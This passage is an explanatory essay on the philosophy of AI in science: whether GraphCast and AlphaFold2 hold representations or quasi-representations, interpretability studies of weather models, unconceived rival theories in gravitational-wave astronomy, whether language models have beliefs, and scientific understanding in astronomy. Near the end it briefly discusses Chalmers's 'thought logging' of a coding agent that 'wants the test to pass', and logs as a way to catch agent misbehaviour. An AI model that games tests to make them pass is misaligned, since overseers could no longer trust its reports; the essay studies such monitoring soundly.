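The paper concludes only that the two arguments should be accepted or rejected together. A realist who accepts the standard argument should accept that AlphaFold2 probably represents proteins accurately. Someone who finds that absurd can reject the standard argument instead. The authors say explicitly that an anti-realist might use their paper in this way, which makes it less odd that Rowbottom, an anti-realist, helped to write it.

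### Whether anything in a network is about anything

Florian Boge, an outside collaborator on the Lingnan project, rejects the step from brains to networks. According to Rowbottom and colleagues, he holds that without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best metaphorical. In a later paper, *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), Boge notes that from a certain vantage point deep networks are "nothing but parametrized functions" of their data, and their learning is just the fitting of parameters. A curve fitted to last year's ice cream sales can predict this year's, but few people would say that the curve has a state that is about ice cream.

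In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) develops a related doubt. Scientists who use an ordinary model interpret its parts as standing for parts of the world, and reason from the model to the world. With a generic deep network, they mostly use the output without interpreting the parts. Emily Sullivan had argued that networks represent in the way highly idealised toy models do, but Kieval replies that users of toy models, unlike users of networks, interpret the models' parts in this way. Kieval thinks a network can still represent its subject if its designers build in knowledge of that subject. AlphaFold2 looks like a good candidate, given its use of a protein's evolutionary relatives and geometrical constraints.

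Kieval's account and the 2024 paper partly concern different kinds of representation. Kieval wants representations that human scientists can reason with, but allows that a network may use representations of its own. The 2024 argument requires only the second kind. Kieval's point does count against the paper's further suggestion that scientists might come to understand proteins by grasping what AlphaFold2 represents, because a state that is useful to a network may not be useful to a person.

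### The retreat to quasi-representations

In a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of the 2024 authors conceded two doubts about the argument and proposed a replacement. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), by Curtis-Trudel and others, presents the replacement in full. Its abstract calls the 2024 argument "our previous" formulation, and Rowbottom's grant paid for the work, so Rowbottom was very probably a co-author.

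The new argument concludes that a successful AI system contains *quasi-representations*, which would count as representations if they were also about their targets. Suppose some pattern of numbers in a weather model rises and falls with the strength of a storm, and the model uses it to calculate the wind. Boge can accept that the pattern exists and is used this way while denying that it is about the storm. This conclusion is weaker than the earlier one, since any representation presumably also meets the conditions for a quasi-representation, so it is at least as probable on the same evidence. It is also compatible with anti-realism and with *selective realism*, the view that success supports belief in only some parts of a theory, such as its mathematical structure.

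The paper defends the new argument against the charge that its weaker claim is trivial. With enough freedom in the pairing, a network's numbers could be matched to the weather or to something unrelated, such as the plot of *Hamlet*. The same problem arises in the argument that a rock implements every computation. If every system contained quasi-representations of everything, the probability that a network contained them would already be 1, and successful forecasts couldn't raise it. The best defence is probably to count only structures that the system uses. If a pattern stands in for storm strength, changing it should change the forecast storm in the right direction, a test that an arbitrary pairing would almost never pass.

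The paper also answers the charge that its conclusion is underspecified. "There is something in there that matches the target" doesn't specify what matches, which features of the target it matches, or how closely. A defender can reply that the standard argument is no more specific, since it doesn't identify which parts of a theory are approximately true. That is a fair reply to a realist, and the paper's main claim is comparative. But the reply won't help a meteorologist decide whether to trust a forecast for a kind of storm that the model has never encountered.

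Both papers draw consequences for explainable AI (XAI), the attempt to make opaque systems intelligible to people. The 2024 paper proposes that, in science, an XAI method should uncover the representations a system actually employs. Many methods don't do this. For example, a heat map of the regions that most influenced a forecast shows which inputs mattered, but not how the model represented them. On the newer view, researchers would presumably look for quasi-representations, which they could do without first settling what makes a state about something. The closest research to this is *mechanistic interpretability*, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms.

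### Inside GraphCast

The 2026 paper uses GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather model, to illustrate how quasi-representations might underlie accurate predictions. In 2023 GraphCast beat the leading operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, and can forecast up to ten days ahead by taking its own predictions as input. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points, stores 512 numbers at each, and updates them in 16 layers.

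MacMillan and Ouellette looked for meaningful patterns in those numbers in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). They trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, which learned 4,096 patterns, or features. It rebuilds the 512 numbers at each point from at most 32 features. One feature was active mainly where there was a tropical cyclone. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best single unit of GraphCast scored 0.01.

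They then changed the feature and watched the forecast. Starting from Hurricane Ida in August 2021, they strengthened or weakened it by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every step of a ten-day forecast. Strengthening it produced a stronger hurricane and weakening it a weaker one, in order. The largest increase gave a runaway, unphysical storm, but the others kept roughly to Ida's path and died down over land. For moderate changes, the wind and pressure around the eye also stayed close to the balance that physics requires:

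g × dZ/dr = v²/r + f × v

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind, g gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. This is the kind of evidence a defender of quasi-representations needs, because the feature matches cyclones and the forecast depends on it in the right way. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that the later layers may only be repairing a disturbed state. Even then, something in those layers would have to keep the storms physically plausible.

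Their other results show how easily a feature can match something in the world. Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast must have inferred the ice from the weather, though they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, and many things in the atmosphere follow the seasons. They also ran the analysis on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. This copy can't forecast anything, but it too had features with daily and yearly cycles, since those cycles were already in the weather data. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns more generally that many interpretability methods assume more about what networks represent than anyone has established.

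It is also unclear which feature would be the quasi-representation of a cyclone. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points on the same layer of GraphCast, and compared the features with 205 cyclones. The best feature's score for cyclone position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and in every autoencoder, information about position, strength and pressure was spread over several features. The overall arrangement recurred, though, and in deeper layers the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. So if GraphCast has a quasi-representation of cyclones, it is probably a pattern spread over several features rather than a single feature. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether GraphCast uses these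 features.

### Physics, interpolation or something new

Knowing that GraphCast has a feature for cyclones doesn't explain how it predicts tomorrow's weather from today's. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) describes three possibilities. The models might only interpolate between situations in their training data, might in effect solve the known equations of physics, or might encode a new representation of the physics. It is hard to tell from predictive success which is right, because all three could produce good forecasts.

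Beylich and colleagues took the numbers from GraphCast's intermediate layers, adjusted them with a simple learned transformation, and passed them to the part of the model that normally produces the final forecast. This showed the forecast as it stood after each layer. They did the same for the models Aurora and ArchesWeather. In all three, the large-scale weather was settled in earlier layers than the finer detail. Large-scale winds were in balance with the pressure field throughout, while smaller-scale winds came into balance only in later layers.

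Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, suspect that the models are solving physical equations, though perhaps not the usual ones. They propose that the numbers at each mesh point act like the position of a particle in an abstract space, and that the layers move these particles towards the minimum of a learned quantity resembling energy. The shift from large scales to small fits this hypothesis but does little to confirm it, since many other procedures would also start with the large scales.

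Their other evidence is that different models seem to represent the atmosphere in similar ways. In preliminary results, Craig and colleagues compared which states are close neighbours in GraphCast and in Aurora, and found agreement of about 0.5 in the mid-latitudes in winter and 0.8 in the tropics. Agreement between different versions of GraphCast was about 0.95. A realist could argue that GraphCast and Aurora agree because both capture something real about the atmosphere. But they might instead agree because both were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional physics-based model.

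Aurora and GraphCast also behave very differently in at least one test. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the temperatures in several AI weather models with the true values and checked whether other quantities improved. They should improve, because warm air expands, so temperature largely determines the height at which the pressure falls to a given level. Aurora's error for the height of the 500-hectopascal level, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, fell by 66 to 82 per cent. GraphCast's error rose by 53 to 162 per cent in three of the four latitude bands. The test was artificial, and GraphCast may have done badly because the combination of fields was unlike anything in its training. Still, a forecaster who understood how temperature and pressure are related would have used the better temperatures to improve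 the heights, which GraphCast mostly failed to do.

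## Rival theories, beliefs in language models, and understanding in astronomy

We can't tell how GraphCast makes its forecasts just from their accuracy. Scientific theories raise a similar problem, because a theory may fit all the evidence and still have a rival that fits equally well. If scientists know about the rival, they can look for an observation that would distinguish between the two, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford worries about rivals nobody has thought of.

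In a 2006 book, Stanford argues from the history of science. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, but this works only if the true theory is one of the candidates, and in the past it often wasn't. Charles Darwin thought that every part of the body sheds particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's features. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. That idea fitted the evidence of the time, and biologists later adopted a version of it. Stanford concludes from such cases that today's scientists are probably missing serious rivals to their own theories.

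The effect on a theory T is easy to calculate. Let E be the evidence, L the claim that the true theory is among those scientists have considered, and u the probability, given E, that it isn't. Then

P(T | E) = P(T | E and L) × (1 − u)

If T has a 99% chance of being right, assuming one of the known candidates is right, but u is 0.4, then T's overall probability is about 0.59. Ruling out every known rival would raise this to 0.60 at most, unless the same evidence also lowered u.

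Some realists reply that u is lower than it used to be, because scientists can now test theories more severely and search more widely for alternatives. Computers are one reason to think so. In *Computational science and unconceived alternatives* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople), Curtis-Trudel, Rowbottom and Li examine this reply and look at gravitational-wave astronomy, which depends on computers at nearly every step.

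Stanford answers the general form of the reply in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, granting that some developments have helped scientists examine more possibilities but arguing that the biggest changes in how science works, such as peer review and the growth of very large projects, have had the opposite effect. Critics also doubt the historical argument itself. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, the argument gives no evidence that plausible unconceived rivals exist in any particular field, though realists still need evidence that such rivals probably don't exist. Both points are reasons to look at one field closely.

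### Searching with templates

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, and those that reach Earth are extremely faint. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them in 2015, measures changes in the length of its four-kilometre arms that are much smaller than a proton. Most of what it records is noise. To find a signal, computers compare the data with *templates*, which are precomputed predictions of the wave that a particular pair of merging black holes or neutron stars would produce.

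In a simplified case, where the noise has the same standard deviation σ at every moment, the score for a template is

ρ = Σ d(t)h(t) / (σ√Σ h(t)²)

Here d(t) is the data and h(t) is the template. The products d(t)h(t) are mostly positive and add up if the data contain a wave shaped like the template, but they mostly cancel if there is only noise, which usually leaves ρ within one or two of zero. A search slides each template along the data and keeps the high values of ρ, often those above about 8. According to Scientific American, real-time searches vary only the two masses of the merging objects and the sizes of their two spins. Later analysis, which takes hours to weeks, refines the description of the source.

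Physicists calculate these templates from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If a wave departs from the theory, its expected score is m times what a perfect template would give, where m, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the best template matches the wave's shape. A wave that would have scored 12 scores 11.6 if m is 0.97, but only 7.2 if m is 0.6, so the search misses it. Larger departures from general relativity are therefore harder to detect. If the departure is smaller, a template with the wrong masses and spins may fit the wave well. Astronomers would then report a pair of black holes that doesn't exist, and general relativity would appear to have passed another test.

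This doesn't make the method circular. Other searches look for a burst of energy that appears in two detectors at nearly the same time, whatever its exact shape, and one of these was the first to detect the 2015 signal. Astronomers can also subtract the best template from the data and check whether anything but noise remains. If something does, the cause could be an approximation or the detector rather than an error in general relativity. As Patton (2020) argues in *Expanding theory testing in general relativity*, it doesn't seem possible in practice to isolate one hypothesis in a gravitational-wave model from the others.

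In 2009 Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius proposed a way to search for departures without first choosing a rival theory. In its simplest form, they take the wave that general relativity predicts at each frequency f and let it vary:

h(f) = h_GR(f) × (1 + αuᵃ) × exp(iβuᵇ)

Here u is proportional to the frequency, α changes the strength of the wave, and β changes its timing. General relativity is the case where α and β are both zero. The exponents a and b depend on the kind of departure, so different theories correspond to different values. The formula therefore covers some theories that nobody has conceived, provided they change the wave in roughly this way. But if astronomers found that β wasn't zero, they would know only that something was wrong, and would still have to think of the theory that explained it.

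General relativity has already had rivals that its supporters overlooked. In one family of theories, the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity, has a very small mass. Philosophers and specialists in relativity did not notice this threat until about 1972, according to *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019). Physicists then found that some of these theories made false predictions however small the mass was, and that the others were violently unstable, which removed the threat. More recent work in particle physics has revived it.

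A graviton with mass would make low-frequency waves travel slightly slower than high-frequency ones:

v ≈ c × [1 − ½(mc²/hf)²]

where h is now Planck's constant. The signal from a merger rises in frequency, so its beginning would lag and the whole signal would be squeezed. Each time astronomers see no squeezing, they can lower the maximum possible mass. They can never show that it is exactly zero, however, and there is always a smaller mass that fits the data. Severe tests shrink this family of rivals without eliminating it.

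The tests have become more severe. In *Testing the Waves*, Koberlein describes recent tests in which physicists looked for echoes after a merger, which general relativity rules out, and found none. With only a decade of observations, physicists can test gravity close to black holes. The case for wider searches is weaker. Computers can work out in great detail what general relativity predicts, but for many rivals nobody yet has equations that a computer can solve reliably for merging black holes, so those rivals have no complete templates, even though somebody has conceived of them. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom includes unconceived models among the threats to realism, and the missing templates look like a good example.

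*What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* proposes using machine learning to explore the alternative theories that the available evidence allows. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a deep-learning system called GWAK that looks for gravitational-wave signals with no template, such as those from collapsing stars. This would help with unexpected signals, but general relativity could probably accommodate the sources of most of them. So far, gravitational-wave astronomy gives realists good reason to think that general relativity is very accurate in the conditions LIGO can test, but much less reason to think that physicists have already thought of every serious rival.

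### Whether language models have beliefs

A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia will usually answer Canberra, perhaps because the language model behind it believes that Canberra is the capital. "Mechanistic Interpretability and Representationalism about Belief", forthcoming in *Philosophy of AI*, is about one version of this explanation. Curtis-Trudel probably wrote it with at least one other person, since the abstract uses "we", while the abstracts of Curtis-Trudel's solo papers tend to use "I".

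*Representationalist folk mentalism* combines two claims. The first is that to have a belief or desire is to have an internal representation with the right content. The second is that language models have such states, or at least robust precursors of them. The authors find the view attractive but think it premature to accept. They argue that neither probing nor intervention studies have found representations of the right sort in state-of-the-art models. Curtis-Trudel's argument for quasi-representations can't supply the missing evidence, because a belief must be about something and a quasi-representation needn't be.

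*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) gives four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate where one would expect the model to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a sentence and its negation as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output.

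A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers. They give the model many sentences, record a list of numbers x from one layer for each, and label each sentence true or false. The probe then learns weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. The probe never receives the sentences themselves. If it correctly classifies new ones, the numbers must contain information that goes along with truth, at least for sentences of that kind.

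That information may not be about truth itself. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe might be picking up something like what experts widely believe, which would match the labels almost as well. Levinstein and Herrmann showed a more basic problem with early probes in *Still no lie detector for language models*. One probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, such as "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

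Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They model the internal numbers for a sentence as

x ≈ μ + τg + τps

where μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g and s are two directions in the space of internal numbers. True and false affirmative sentences differ along g + s, so a probe trained only on those learns that direction. Negated sentences differ along g − s. The probe's ability to separate them depends on (g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|², which is zero if g and s are equally long. If s is longer, the probe gets the answers backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence can isolate g, which also works for new topics. The early failure was therefore partly a failure of the probe, and doesn't show that the model had no general representation of truth.

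Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Intervention studies* test this by changing the model's internal numbers (for example, by adding a multiple of w) and checking the output. MacMillan and Ouellette did this for GraphCast's cyclone feature, and Kenneth Li and colleagues did it with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When Li's team altered the model's internal record of the board, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The choice of concepts still mattered, because later researchers found a much simpler pattern when they looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of "black" and "white".

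The evidence for belief has improved since the early probes. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that large models do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for accuracy and use, and moderately well on coherence. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that worked across subjects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), published in the same journal as the forthcoming paper, that language models meet the conditions several philosophical theories place on representation, though they admit the data aren't decisive. The forthcoming paper's verdict is probably too strong if it means that nobody has found anything belief-like. It is easier to defend if the question is whether these states are beliefs or only something similar.

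*Acceptance* is one state similar to belief. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act accordingly, without believing it. Friedman and Duede note that acceptances guide action, apply across subjects and are fairly coherent, so a state could pass most of the tests without being a belief. Telling the two apart requires varying the practical stakes, which affect what the lawyer accepts but not what the lawyer believes.

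A model can also represent somebody else's belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* reports decoding various characters' beliefs from a model's internal numbers, and changing the model's answers by altering those numbers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied how models keep such beliefs separate from the facts. A model told that Anna thinks a red cup is blue can answer correctly about both Anna's belief and the cup's colour. They found that the stored colour isn't marked as belonging to Anna's belief or to reality. The model separates the two when it retrieves a colour to answer a question. Finding "blue" inside the model therefore doesn't show that the model takes the cup to be blue.

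The forthcoming paper presents its criticism as a roadmap for further research. A convincing experiment might change a model's representation of Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney. If this changed the model's belief, the model should also place the parliament in Sydney and send a traveller there to visit an embassy. It should do so in different languages and whether the stakes are high or low. It should also still report correctly that someone else thinks the capital is Canberra.

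Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief* that facts about belief depend on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on deep architecture. If he is right, the absence of the right representations wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs. The forthcoming paper is compatible with this, since it targets only the representationalist view.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) is more optimistic about interpreting AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities. He sets researchers the challenge of *thought logging*, or keeping a running record of these attitudes. A log for a coding agent might contain the entries "believes that the test fails" and "wants the test to pass". The log would be very useful for predicting what the agent will do next. If the forthcoming paper is right, nobody can yet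 establish that the entries describe real beliefs, but that is a reason to work on Chalmers's challenge rather than abandon it.

Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour instead. They argue that probes and similar tools are too fragile to settle which mental states a model has, and want researchers to combine them with severe tests of what the model does in many settings. On this approach, the entry "believes that the test fails" would be weak evidence of a belief until researchers had checked that the agent acts accordingly when the task and the stakes change. A log might still help to catch misbehaviour before anyone had settled whether its entries recorded beliefs, acceptances or somebody else's thoughts.

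### Understanding in astronomy

In December 2025 Curtis-Trudel, by then at Cincinnati, organised a two-day workshop at Ohio State, "Philosophy Sees the Algorithm", with the astronomer Yuan-Sen Ting and the philosopher Siyu Yao. The discussions led to a short article in *Nature Astronomy*, *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, in which Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) ask what astronomers should want from AI beyond faster work.

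They think some AI researchers have an outdated picture of astronomy. Papers in which a system rediscovers Newton's laws from data attract many citations in machine learning but have had little effect on astronomy, where progress depends mostly on new observations. Astronomers already know the main forces that shape galaxies, and their simulations reproduce much of what telescopes show. To understand how galaxies evolve, they also need to grasp which features matter and how a particular history led to a particular structure, and to be able to explain this to others.

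The authors recommend the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea of *pragmatic understanding*, which is the ability to use one's knowledge, tools and standards to achieve scientific aims reliably. It comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. Twenty years ago some astronomers dismissed simulations as not real theory, but the field now accepts them, with checks against observations. AI could come to be accepted in the same way. An astronomer who can't follow how a network works might still know which galaxies it classifies well, how to check its answers and when not to rely on it.

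This is a sensible account of how people can use opaque tools, but it fits awkwardly with the end of the article, where the authors write of a tool that "cannot itself understand" and call understanding the universe "a distinctly human project". If understanding is a practical skill, it isn't obvious why an AI system that reliably achieves scientific aims should have none. They could reply that understanding also involves communicating with others and seeing what makes a scientific story worth telling. They say language models struggle with this, but also that the limitation may be merely technical.

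Ting and colleagues use Herbert Simon's distinction between *well-structured* problems, which have a clear goal, well-defined methods and a definite test of success, and *ill-structured* ones, where someone must first work out what the problem is. They argue that AI does well at the first kind, but that breakthroughs more often come from *problem-finding*, such as noticing that an observation doesn't fit the accepted framework.

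Their evidence for AI's problem-solving includes language models that reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, and a system that solved olympiad mathematics problems with proofs that a computer can check. Olympiad problems have clear goals and definite tests of success, but contestants often have to find the method, so AI can do more than follow set procedures. The results are less informative about problem-finding, since the organisers chose the problems and knew that they could be solved. Astronomy also has no program that can check whether an explanation of a galaxy's history is correct.

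In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians seek human understanding, not just a stock of proved theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. Its 1976 proof relied on a huge computer calculation and caused much controversy, which Thurston attributed to a desire to understand the proof rather than to doubts about whether it was correct.

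The most original worry in the article is about *pursuit*, the stage between having an idea and accepting it, when scientists decide what to work on. How long a project takes has always affected this choice. Suppose one project is worth 10 units and takes ten months, while another is worth 3 and takes six, so the first gives 1 unit a month and the second 0.5. If AI cuts the second to three weeks of data analysis, it gives about 4 units a month, while astronomers working on the first still have to wait for a telescope. They may now choose the second, although nobody thinks it has become more important.

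That could be reasonable, since easy work can still be useful. The danger is that easy projects keep arriving and astronomers never get to the difficult one, particularly if universities reward the number of papers. Ting and colleagues want astronomers to state openly what makes a question worth pursuing, so that the criteria don't change without anyone deciding to change them. Reducing the effort involved can also help. According to a talk abstract on World Wide, a listing of academic seminars, the main benefit of many uses of deep learning in gravitational-wave astrophysics is that they make puzzling signals easier to investigate. Astronomers who wouldn't spend a month on a strange signal may be willing to spend an afternoon on it.

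If AI makes ideas and analysis easier to produce while telescope time stays scarce, choosing between ideas will matter more. Choosing between papers will too, because AI could produce passable ones faster than reviewers can pick out the important ones. Ting and colleagues would keep human reviewers for this job. They cite research suggesting that reviewers may rate proposals and papers with a lot of AI-generated content lower in some respects, though they acknowledge more than one interpretation. Reviewers may be noticing a lack of insight, or they may simply dislike prose that reads as if a machine wrote it.
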